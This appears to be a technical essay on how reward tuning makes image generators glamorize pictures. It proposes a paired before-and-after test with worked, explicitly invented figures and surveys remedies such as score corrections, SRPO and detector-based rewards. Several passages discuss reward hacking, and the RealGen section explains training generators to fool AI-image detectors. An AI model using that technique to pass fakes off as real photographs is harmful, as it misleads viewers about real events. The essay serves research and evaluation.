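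An experiment by Alvero and colleagues seems to support treating AI pictures differently from retouched photographs, although the comparison isn't equal. They asked 570 Americans to assess job applicants. Some profiles varied between participants, showing ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or very attractive AI-generated faces. Everyone also judged the same 12 real candidates. Participants who had seen the AI faces recommended 72.5% of these candidates for interview, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen only ordinary photographs, and rated them slightly less trustworthy. Seeing retouched photographs had no such effect.

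However, the retouching was mild, equivalent to a one-tap phone filter, while the researchers had chosen the AI faces for their beauty. Those faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. Photographs of equally beautiful people might have done the same harm. The experiment shows that idealized faces can hurt real people who appear beside them, but not that AI makes the harm worse.

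Real photographs can also lose credibility when convincing fakes are common. After a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, some opposition accounts dismissed a photograph of the children's graves as AI-generated, although later checks confirmed it was authentic. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) blame both AI fakes and a long history of official dishonesty, and don't single out glamour. But if viewers learn to treat cinematic light as a sign of AI, as the anthropologist did with the smiling children, they may also start to doubt photojournalists' most striking pictures.

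## How to test a generator for glamorization

The missing test would compare how one generator depicts documented events before and after reward tuning. It would take fairly few resources: captions, both versions of the generator, and people to mark what they see in the pictures. The usual evaluations can't replace this test because they either count glamour as quality or ignore it.

### What the usual evaluations miss

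A preference score is a poor detector of glamour because glamour can raise it. *Guidance Matters* (2026) varied only the colour saturation of 20 real photographs from COCO and scored each version. HPSv2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the photographs. A higher score after tuning could therefore just mean stronger colour, and it doesn't reliably mean fewer defects. When Hong and colleagues paired clean pictures with malformed ones, HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 108 of 202 pairs.

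Public votes have a similar weakness, as the simulated leaderboard showed for attractive faces. Votes are even harder to interpret when the prompt itself asks for glamour. Arena classes about 43% of its image prompts as "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery", and its sample prompt for that category asks for an "award-winning" look and soft golden light. The more glamorous picture may be the better response to a prompt like that. Arena now ranks models separately for seven kinds of prompt and filters out about 15% of prompts as noise, but it doesn't describe any adjustment for visual style.

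Prompt-matching checks measure whether the requested things are present, so they usually don't penalize extra styling. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained generators using a critic, a vision-language model that rewrites the prompt when a picture gets something wrong. They told the critic to put warm sunset light in every rewrite. Sunset light appeared in 1.4% to 2.7% of test pictures before training, and in 82% to 99.6% after training with two existing methods. With one of these methods, Qwen-Image-2512's prompt-matching score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6, so that score alone would not have revealed the added sunset light.

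Some scores even tend to be higher for pictures with unwanted content. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used prompts that mention something without asking to see it, such as "The coach is as fierce as a tiger." They compared pairs of pictures from the same prompt and generator in which only one picture wrongly showed the thing mentioned. CLIP's matching score, PickScore and HPSv2 were each higher for the mistaken picture in 64% to 66% of pairs.

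### Benchmarks and leaderboards that come closer

Asking which picture looks more real gives different results from asking which one people prefer. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RealBench, a benchmark built from 1,000 photographs and their captions. Vision-language models choose the more realistic of two pictures, sometimes with a real photograph as one of the two. The open generator Bagel scored 31.2 on HPSv2.1, which predicts human preference, but won only 5% of its contests against photographs. The paper's own system, with its prompt rewriter on, scored 28.2 and won 50%.

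FLUX.1 Krea and FLUX.1 [dev] tied on the public leaderboard, but here Krea won 38% of its contests against photographs and [dev] won 13%. A specific question about realism can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't show up in general votes. The judges were AI models, though, and many of the photographs came from Pixabay and Pexels, free photography sites where polished pictures are common, so a glamorized picture could pass this test by looking like a good stock photograph.

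Other evaluations separate beauty from accuracy. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) keeps separate leaderboards for prompt matching, perceptual quality and aesthetic quality, and its prompt-matching judge is told to ignore beauty. For *PortraitGen* (2026), annotators scored lighting and colour separately from content, clarity and composition. Both designs stop golden light from counting as accuracy, but neither penalizes unrequested golden light.

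The closest thing to a test for unrequested styling is the probe that Li and colleagues used to find the sunsets. A vision-language model checks the pictures for styles that the critic tends to add, and its results correlated at 0.98 with those of a second rater. Their published results cover light, a vintage-film look and plain backgrounds, so researchers would need to extend the probe to faces and poses.

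Chatbot leaderboards already correct for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(people choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz))

Here z is the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, such as length, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. The software estimates γ, the effect of that feature on votes, together with the models' scores. Length affected votes much more than headings, bold text or lists did. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

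The same formula could work for images, with saturation, contrast or smiles as the features. Suppose model A's pictures have a saturation of 0.6 and model B's have 0.4, so z is 0.2 before any rescaling. If γ is 2, A wins 60% of the votes even when the models are otherwise equal, and the correction would rank them as equal. LMSYS warns that such a correction relies on observed votes, so it can't rule out hidden causes. For example, if better generators also use stronger colour, the correction would unfairly lower their scores. It would also have to leave out styling that the prompt requested. The correction can only adjust a ranking, because votes don't show whether reward tuning caused the stronger colour.

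### A before-and-after test

The test starts with about 400 photographs whose subject, place and date are on record. Some should be dull (a bus depot, a council meeting), some grim (a flooded street, a field hospital) and some festive (a street party, a wedding). Obscure pictures from news or city archives are best, because a generator may have memorized famous ones.

Someone captions each photograph with who or what is in it and what is happening, but leaves out light, colour, mood and camera position. A second person, who hasn't seen the photographs, marks any styling that a caption specifies or clearly implies. That styling doesn't count against the generator for that caption.

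The base model and the reward-tuned model each make one picture per caption, with the same starting noise, number of steps and guidance setting. Any prompt expander stays off. Researchers can then repeat the test with the expander on and each model at its recommended settings, to see what users get. Outsiders can't make the main comparison on closed commercial services, because they can't run the base model. Huang and colleagues note that GPT-Image and Nano Banana also rewrite prompts without showing the new text.

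Raters then mark five fixed traits, which cover all four parts of glamorization.

| Trait | When to mark it |
|---|---|
| Saturated colour | Colours are clearly stronger than in a set of ordinary reference photographs |
| Dramatic light | Golden light, rim light, visible beams or very deep contrast |
| Low camera angle | The camera looks up at the main subject from below chest height |
| Smoothed skin | An adult face in close view has no visible pores, lines or blemishes |
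| Unrequested smile | Someone smiles and the caption doesn't imply it |

The raters see one picture at a time, in random order, without knowing which model made it. We don't ask whether they like it, because Mannering and colleagues found that the wording of the question changes how much attractiveness counts. The original photographs are mixed in with the generated pictures so that the raters hold both to the same standard. Two people rate each picture, and a third settles disagreements. Some disagreement is normal. When Huang and colleagues had two people label 2,841 images for a similar kind of mistake, agreement reached a kappa of 0.68, and about a fifth of the images remained ambiguous.

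The test also needs a control model, another copy of the base model trained by the same method for the same number of steps, but on a reward with no aesthetic content. That reward could come from the object detector that Hong and colleagues used. Without a control, researchers can't separate the effect of the aesthetic reward from changes that any reward training might cause, such as the drift toward cartoons that Black and colleagues saw when they rewarded only prompt matching. A detector favors simple scenes, so a second control could use a reward like the data-free baseline of Abdel Magid and colleagues.

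### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The researchers decide in advance to call a picture "styled" if it has at least two of the five traits, and "plain" otherwise. In 120 of 400 pairs, the base model's picture is plain and the tuned model's is styled. In 40 pairs the reverse is true, and in the other 240 both pictures get the same label. The share of styled pictures is therefore (120 − 40)/400, or 20 percentage points, higher for the tuned model.

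McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 160 pairs that changed, which should split about evenly if tuning has no effect:

(120 − 40)² / (120 + 40) = 6,400 / 160 = 40

If there were no real effect, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 40 less than once in a billion tests. This shows that the shift is real but doesn't measure its size, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 26 points.

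If raters call 30% of the base model's pictures styled and 50% of the tuned model's, the share has risen by 20 points. If the control model's share rose by 5 points, then 15 of those 20 are specific to the aesthetic reward. The shift can also be compared with the original photographs. If raters call 25% of the photographs styled, tuning has taken the generator from slightly above their rate to twice their rate. But if raters call 45% of them styled, the tuned model is closer to the photographs than the base model was, and it would be hard to call the overall result a distortion. This comparison works only for the whole set, because the captions don't specify how any one scene was lit.

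### Comparing the shift across subjects

An overall shift of 20 points doesn't show that tuning glamorizes pictures regardless of subject. Both of these invented results add up to the same 120 and 40 pairs:

| Subject | Pairs | Even result: became styled, became plain | Net shift | Uneven result: became styled, became plain | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 160 | 48, 16 | 20 points | 52, 12 | 25 points |
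| Grim | 120 | 36, 12 | 20 points | 14, 14 | 0 points |
| Festive | 120 | 36, 12 | 20 points | 54, 14 | 33 points |

The even result supports the claim, because the shift is clearly above zero for every kind of subject. In the uneven result, the tuned model prettifies parties and bus depots but not floods, which is much less worrying for news pictures. The 33-point gap between festive and grim subjects has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

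The even result is weaker evidence than it looks. Its margin of error for the difference between grim and festive subjects is also about 15 points, so the test could miss a fairly large difference. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about nine times as many pairs.

Changes in percentage points can also mislead when subjects start from different levels. Suppose tuning triples the odds of styling for every subject, a uniform effect like the one in the golden-light calculation. The share of grim pictures that are styled might then rise from 5% to 14%, and the share of festive pictures from 50% to 75%. The shifts are 9 and 25 points, although the pressure from the reward is the same. Researchers should report the change in odds as well.

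### Where the test can go wrong

This design produces 1,600 pictures, so researchers may want to use an AI judge instead of people. The judge could have the same bias as the reward and treat smooth skin as normal. It could also overcount changes, as the AI judges used by Seo and colleagues did when they reported far more skin lightening than people did. Agreement between two AI judges isn't enough, because they may share a bias. Even high overall agreement with people, like the 85% for Guo and colleagues' judge, isn't enough if the judge misses more smoothed skin in the tuned model's pictures than in the base model's. Researchers should compare the judge's ratings with people's separately for each model.

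Scores from a judge that supplied the training reward are no use as evidence. Ye and colleagues trained their generator to fool two detectors of AI images, so its good scores from those two were predictable. A third detector, not used in training, gives better evidence. Its average "real" score rose from 15 for FLUX.1 [dev], the starting model, to 32 for the tuned version.

Software that measures traits needs testing on real photographs, because Xu found that a scorer's apparent bias can reverse between generated and real faces. Xu also tested the measuring tools by editing pictures by known amounts. The skin-tone measure followed the edits well on real faces, explaining 79% of the variation, but the body-width measure explained only 2% on generated bodies. A study that relied on the body-width measure could miss a real change in body shape.

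Some traits can't be changed alone. Xu gives three conditions for testing a trait by editing: the rest of the picture stays fixed, the edit leaves no damage that affects the score, and a reliable measure of the trait exists. Saturation probably meets all three, but a low camera angle doesn't, because moving the camera redraws the whole scene. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a reward favors saturated color, but for low angles they have to compare generators. Traits also occur together in finished pictures. For example, a low sun makes colors warmer and shadows deeper, so shifts in saturation and dramatic light may be one change counted twice.

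Captions can add drama, especially if a language model writes them. Even without the sunset instruction, Li and colleagues' critic added unrequested settings or lighting in 59% to 74% of its rewrites. Accurate details can add drama too. If a caption mentions that neighbours called a man a hero, the generator may draw him in a heroic pose, much as it drew the coach's tiger.

Names the generator doesn't recognize are another risk. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Midjourney produces similar "default images" for many unrelated prompts, and that unknown terms can trigger them. The name of a small village might trigger one. Raters should therefore record whether each picture shows the subject in the caption, and researchers should report how many do not.

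Testing five traits on three kinds of subject means 15 tests. If tuning had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 54%. Standard corrections solve this and miss few real effects when those effects are strong. Of Xu's 36 main tests, 22 were significant before correction and 20 afterwards.

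## Changes to the reward that limit glamorization

Several changes to the reward reduce some aspects of glamorization, but no published experiment shows that any of them eliminates it. Developers can weaken the link between scores and attractive faces, reduce over-saturated colour and make pictures look more like photographs. Some of these changes remove unrequested styling, while others replace one default look with another. None of the experiments measured heroic poses or tested pictures of documented events.

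### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the scores of a finished preference model. They want a score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that don't mention looks, they choose the corrected score Ŝ that minimizes

||S − Ŝ||² + λ × I(A;Ŝ)

Here S is the original score and A is the face's attractiveness, predicted by a separate network. The first term is the squared difference between S and the corrected score Ŝ. It keeps the two close, so Ŝ still reflects things like sharpness and well-drawn eyes. The second term is the mutual information between A and Ŝ, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are unrelated. λ is the weight on the second term, and the researchers set it to eight times the variance of the original scores.

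They allow only a simple correction:

Ŝ = S + β0 × A + β1

Software fits the numbers β0 and β1, which are unrelated to the KL weight β. Suppose β0 is −2 and β1 is 1. The score of a face with attractiveness 0.9 then drops from 10 to 9.2, while the score of a face with attractiveness 0.3 rises from 9.5 to 9.9, so the less attractive face now scores higher.

Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. If both quantities follow bell curves, this drop removes about 93% of the mutual information between them. They also tested PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS, and the remaining correlation was 0.11 or less in all 20 combinations of score and generator.

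Mannering and colleagues don't report training a generator on the corrected score, so its effect on pictures is unknown, though the exp(b/β) result gives a rough estimate. If the distributions are normal and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, tuning shifts average attractiveness by the correlation divided by β. At β = 0.2, the correction would reduce the shift from about 1.7 standard deviations to less than half of one. But at β = 0.05, the small remaining correlation would cause about as much beautification as the original correlation would at β = 0.2.

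Because the attractiveness predictor is imperfect, a generator could also gain reward during training by making faces that people find beautiful but the predictor scores too low. The fitted numbers might become inaccurate as the generator changes, so a developer would probably have to refit them during training. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the correction inherits the predictor's biases.

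### Subtracting styling instead

The same idea could apply to glamorization more generally, with a measure of styling in place of A. The correction might be

corrected score = original score − c × unrequested styling

where c is a fitted number. Saturation is easy to measure from pixels, and software can detect smiles. Dramatic light and low camera angles are harder.

The developer would also need to know what the user requested. Mannering and colleagues' linear formula doesn't include the prompt, so applying it to "a photo of an attractive face" would wrongly lower the scores of the faces that best match the prompt. A styling correction would need a language model or a person to judge, for example, that "wedding at sunset" calls for golden light but "wedding" alone doesn't.

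Like the style correction for leaderboards, this one would penalize any real quality that tends to accompany the styling. Even a perfect correction would only make the reward neutral, so tuning would stop adding golden light but wouldn't remove any that the base model had learned from filtered or hand-picked images.

### Adding a second reward

Hong and colleagues left the preference score alone and added ArtifactReward, which penalizes visible defects. They built it from about 200 labelled images, without training a new network. A vision-language model looks at a picture and answers whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

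probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

Software improves the question by repeatedly collecting images that the model got wrong, rewriting the question based on those errors, and keeping the versions that work best. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, blending errors and badly placed objects. ArtifactReward was 80% accurate on the team's 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures, and ImageReward was next best at 68%.

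The table gives the effect of adding it when training the two sizes of Janus-Pro, as graded by GPT-4o.

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |

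Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised realism and lowered aesthetic scores in both models. It removed 28% of the aesthetic gain from HPS training in the small model and 71% in the large one. When added to training with the object detector, which doesn't reward beauty, it raised aesthetic scores, though barely in the large model. So ArtifactReward doesn't seem to penalize attractive pictures in general. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colour, which fits this pattern.

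ArtifactReward therefore removes only styling that looks like a mistake. Its question to the model includes an instruction to disregard "deliberate artistic styles". An image of a flood in tasteful golden light, with calm faces and correct hands, contains no artifact, so it would lose no reward.

Lee and colleagues combined four rewards in Krea 2 after finding that two were not enough. When they trained only for aesthetics and prompt following, the generator learned to make pictures that looked fine at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose vision-language judges often missed these errors, so the team trained a separate model to find them. Their prompt-following reward breaks each prompt into requirements that a judge can check one by one.

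Such a checklist works well against ignored requests, but like other prompt-matching checks, it will usually miss styling that the user didn't request. When every picture in a group passes the list and has no defects, the aesthetic reward alone determines which one ranks highest.

Mixing rewards can still dilute the aesthetic bonus, as in the golden-light example. But Krea hasn't published its reward weights or a comparison with and without each reward, and it calls the aesthetic reward the main driver.

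Shen and colleagues are sceptical of mixing rewards for another reason. Developers sometimes combine HPSv2.1, which leads to over-saturated pictures, with CLIP's matching score, which leads to underexposed ones. They think this produces a compromise between the two biases without removing either. Their example is a single prompt about a girl riding a wolf, which is limited evidence for the objection.

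### Comparing scores under opposite words

Shen and colleagues' own method, SRPO, rewards the difference between a picture's scores under wanted and unwanted words. Models like HPSv2.1 turn a picture into a list of numbers, f, and a text into another list, C, and the score depends on how well the two lists line up. The reward is therefore

reward = f · C(wanted) − f · C(unwanted)

In an invented example, the wanted description is "realistic photo" and the unwanted one is "CG render". A glossy picture scores 0.30 as a photo and 0.31 as a render, so its reward is −0.01. A plainer picture scores 0.28 and 0.25, so its reward is 0.03. The glossy picture has the higher ordinary score, but the plainer one has the higher SRPO reward.

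For FLUX.1 [dev], the share of "excellent" human ratings for overall quality rose from 5.3% to 29.4%, alongside the gains in realism and aesthetics. The average HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no progress. SRPO also needed only 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

Ye and colleagues, who built a rival system, independently tested SRPO on their realism benchmark, with GPT-5 as the judge. SRPO's images won 41% of comparisons with real photographs, slightly more than FLUX.1 Krea's images did.

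Whether subtraction removes a particular style depends on the wording of the two descriptions. The bonus for golden light, for example, cancels out only if it is equal under both. If the preference model associates "realistic photo" with attractive stock photography, some of that bonus will remain. Shen and colleagues didn't measure this.

SRPO also lets a developer choose a generator's default style. The researchers chose realism for their main model, but with different words they made pictures brighter or darker and shifted them toward comics or concept art. A developer could try "unposed news photograph" against "cinematic portrait", but the preference model would have to understand both phrases. "Painting", the most common style word in the training prompts, gave the best results, while the rarer "cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts. For some rare styles, such as Renaissance art,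 users had to include the style word in their own prompts even after training.

The method has to be changed for scores that don't depend on the prompt, such as those from an aesthetic predictor. For that case, Shen and colleagues compared each picture's score with the score of a slightly noisy copy, which also reduced reward hacking. In another variation, they trained on real photographs instead of the generator's own pictures, and the results were still more realistic.

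### Rewarding pictures that pass as photographs

Ye and colleagues dropped human preferences from the reward. Their system, RealGen, rewards images that AI-image detectors classify as real. One detector checks for visible signs, such as greasy skin or unnatural background blur, and the other for statistical traces that people can't see. A third reward measures the match to the prompt, to keep the generator from gaining realism by departing from what the prompt describes.

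In a comparison of this reward with two preference scores, each training run started from FLUX.1 [dev]. The "Effort" column gives the average probability that the generated images are real, according to a detector not used in training.

| Reward | Chosen over a real photograph | GPT-5 realism score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.6% | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 45.2 | 12.8 |
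| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 39.0 | 11.5 |
| Detectors | 43.4% | 92.8 | 31.7 |

The detector reward did best on every measure. The preference scores had mixed effects. Ye and colleagues say that these scores pushed pictures toward cartoonish or artistic styles and left skin looking oily, and the Effort detector identified the resulting pictures as generated more easily. Yet GPT-5 selected these pictures over real photographs more often than it selected the base model's. It may have wrongly treated some of the polish as realism, or the preference training may have fixed obvious faults.

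Realism didn't have to lower preference scores. Without its prompt rewriter, RealGen averaged 13.61 on HPSv3, almost the same as the base model's 13.58. With the rewriter, its score fell to 11.11, although GPT-5 chose its pictures over photographs more often. During training, the rewriter had learned to add "flaws and imperfections" and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". These additions made the pictures more believable but lowered their preference scores, which fits the earlier evidence that HPSv3 penalizes roughness.

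This approach should reduce waxy skin and artificial blur, since the detectors respond to both. It is unlikely to reduce beauty, drama or cheerfulness as such, because a real photograph can have all three. The training photographs came from the HPSv3 dataset and were already attractive. The default output would probably become a good stock photograph or, with the rewriter on, a good phone snapshot. Either would look less like AI, but a phone snapshot of smiling flood victims would still misrepresent people who were terrified.

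The detector reward also makes fakes harder to identify, including for detection software that wasn't used in training. This may not matter much in advertising or illustration, but viewers can sometimes tell from obvious gloss that a picture of a war or a politician isn't a record of something that happened. RealGen removes that clue without making the content more accurate.

### Learning from reference pictures

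*The Image as Its Own Reward*, from November 2025, describes an adversarial reward. A reward model learns to distinguish a set of reference pictures from the generator's pictures, and the generator learns to make pictures that the reward model classifies as references. Because the reward model keeps changing during training, a trick that earns reward at one stage may stop working at the next.

The researchers first tried this with PickScore and Stable Diffusion 3. Whenever the generator's average score rose above the references' average, they treated this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained PickScore to favor the references. The final PickScore was almost the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning (22.78 versus 22.82), but human experts preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of comparisons. Some bias remained, since the tuned pictures beat the original model's on aesthetics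 but lost on quality.

They then replaced PickScore with a reward built on DINO. Experts preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images to those of the original model's 72.4% of the time, and quality and prompt matching also improved.

The richer colour that the paper lists among its gains probably comes from the reference pictures. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made them, and its developers had fine-tuned it on bright, detailed images. The adversarial reward trains a generator to produce images that resemble the references, so it passed on Qwen-Image's look. With anime or science-fiction references, the same method produced those styles. The method replaces one house style with another more openly than any other remedy does, because the developer picks the new style by hand.

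A developer could use ordinary archive photographs as references, including some of dull days, tired faces and bad weather. About 200 references worked as well as 1,000 in the paper's test, so collecting them would be feasible. The references would have to vary by subject, or the generator might learn to make even weddings look dull. Nobody seems to have tried this as a remedy for glamorization.

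### Staying closer to the base model

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a generator can exploit flaws in the reward model even with a KL penalty. But the penalty affects strong and weak preferences differently, which matters if the reward favors glamour only slightly.

Raters in the earlier example choose golden light 65% of the time. If they also choose well-drawn hands over malformed ones 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives good hands a bonus of 2.94, compared with 0.62 for the light. The table shows how common both traits are after tuning with different penalties, assuming that 5% of the base model's pictures have golden light and half have good hands.

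| β | Golden light | Well-drawn hands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 9% | 95% |

Raising β from 0.2 to 1 prevents most of the added golden light and only slightly reduces the improvement in the hands. By this calculation, a strong penalty is a fairly good remedy, because it keeps the improvements that nearly everyone wants and gives up those that people only slightly prefer. The advantage is smaller for a generator that already draws hands well, because the remaining improvements may be subtle, and raters may prefer them no more strongly than they prefer the light.

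In practice, the penalty can block most of the improvement in reward, though this evidently depends on the setting. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports that adding a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning cut the final PickScore from 22.82 to 21.84. The untuned model scored 21.70, so the penalty blocked about seven-eighths of the gain, and the paper says the pictures also looked worse. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, training with a penalty reached the same reward as training without one, but took longer. *The Image as Its Own Reward* describes choosing the size of the penalty as delicate, since a large one restricts learning and a small one fails to prevent reward hacking.

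Early stopping also limits how far the generator moves, but the usual signals for when to stop come too late to prevent glamorization. A developer who waits for the scores to collapse, as they did in Hong and colleagues' HPS run, may already have accepted over-saturated colour while the scores were rising. A better rule would be to stop when the share of styled pictures in a fixed test set passes a limit. The developer would have to check often. Shen and colleagues saw visible changes within 30 steps when training directly on the reward's gradient, though GRPO took more than 100.

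Neither method changes which images the reward scores highly, so the glamorized styling will appear if a developer later removes the penalty or resumes training to fix something else.

### Changing whose taste counts

All the remedies so far accept the raters' choices and try to limit their effects. Developers could instead collect different choices, for example by asking raters about fidelity. Mannering and colleagues consider their finding about the wording of the question more durable than their score correction, because the wording affects the data itself.

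They also suggest copying parts of ImageReward's procedure. Its annotators describe each picture and rate it on several scales before ranking the pictures, which may slow them down and draw their attention to quality. In Mannering and colleagues' study, participants who took longer showed less attractiveness bias, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. No experiment has trained two reward models on the same pictures, judged by annotators given differently worded instructions, to show how much of the change in their judgments carries over to the models' scores.

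Rewording the question that raters answer can also introduce a new preference. Raters who look for fidelity may favor crisp, evenly lit photographs and mark down deliberate blur. For documentary pictures, it might be better to ask whether the light, mood and pose fit the event described in the caption.

Another option is to reward images for matching an individual user's taste instead of an average one. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces a dataset of 70,000 personal ratings and a preference model that predicts how a particular user will rate a picture. It reports that existing approaches produced oversaturated, generic images, whereas optimizing for the new model changed composition as well. Predictions were still difficult where users strongly disagreed, which is where a personal model would be most useful. Human evaluators also systematically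 preferred its photorealistic pictures to the "AI look". That preference works against glamorization, but it is still an average taste because most evaluators shared it.

Personal rewards might not reduce the total amount of glamour either. Suppose half of all users choose golden light 80% of the time and the other half have no preference, so the average is still 65%. A single reward at β = 0.2 puts golden light in 54% of everyone's pictures. Personal rewards would put it in 98% of the first group's pictures and 5% of the second's, or about 52% overall. Each user gets what they like, which addresses Guo and colleagues' complaint about average taste. But personal rewards don't make the pictures more accurate, because the weather during a flood doesn't depend on the viewer's taste.

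A system can also learn a user's taste as they work. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) has users mark pictures as liked or disliked, then compares the two sets one visual feature at a time to find out what the user cares about. Users were satisfied after 11.2 rounds on average, compared with 13.9 for a competing method. The methods had similar automatic aesthetic scores, so the system doesn't seem to work just by adding polish. But 11 rounds is a lot of effort to get away from a default style, and the method assumes that users can recognize the picture they want, which someone trying to find out what an earthquake looked like can't do.

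### Letting users set the style

User controls leave the reward unchanged but make its effects easier to override. *AttriCtrl* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives users four settings from 0 to 1, for brightness, detail, realism and safety. Brightness is the average brightness of the pixels. Detail is the entropy of the grey tones, which is higher when the pixels' shades vary more. For realism, CLIP measures how much closer a picture is to a description of a real photograph with natural lighting than to a description of a cartoon or painting. A small added network turns each setting into extra input alongside the prompt, and the generator, FLUX, stays unchanged.

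Ten participants compared series of pictures made with gradually increasing settings. They chose AttriCtrl's series as the most natural and coherent 86% of the time, far more often than series made with prompts such as "with 30% brightness" or with an image editor. The controls therefore seem to change pictures in the intended direction.

The controls are much less precise than users might expect from a scale of 0 to 1. The average gap between the requested and measured values was 0.21 for brightness, 0.25 for realism and 0.36 for detail. If the requested values are spread evenly, a generator that ignored the setting and always landed on 0.5 would miss by 0.25 on average. Part of the error could come from pictures that respond correctly but are all somewhat too detailed, so we can't conclude from these gaps that the controls fail. But setting realism to 0.8 doesn't guarantee a picture that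 measures 0.8. The realism and detail settings also affect each other slightly.

None of the four settings covers drama, facial beauty, mood or pose. Chen and colleagues' method could presumably handle saturation, which is as easy to calculate as brightness, but a setting for heroic styling would first need a reliable way to measure it. Krea 2 instead has a style-reference system that copies the look of one or more example pictures at a strength the user chooses, so an editor could supply a plain archive photograph as the example. According to Lee and colleagues, the main difficulty is that objects from the example can appear in the new picture, which would be a serious fault in a picture of a real event.

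Controls also need a default setting. Most people won't change it, so whoever chooses it still decides how a flood looks to a user who types only "a flood". A service could default to a plain style when a prompt names a real person, place or date, and to a polished style otherwise. That rule would be simple to explain, and it would limit glamorization where it does the most harm.
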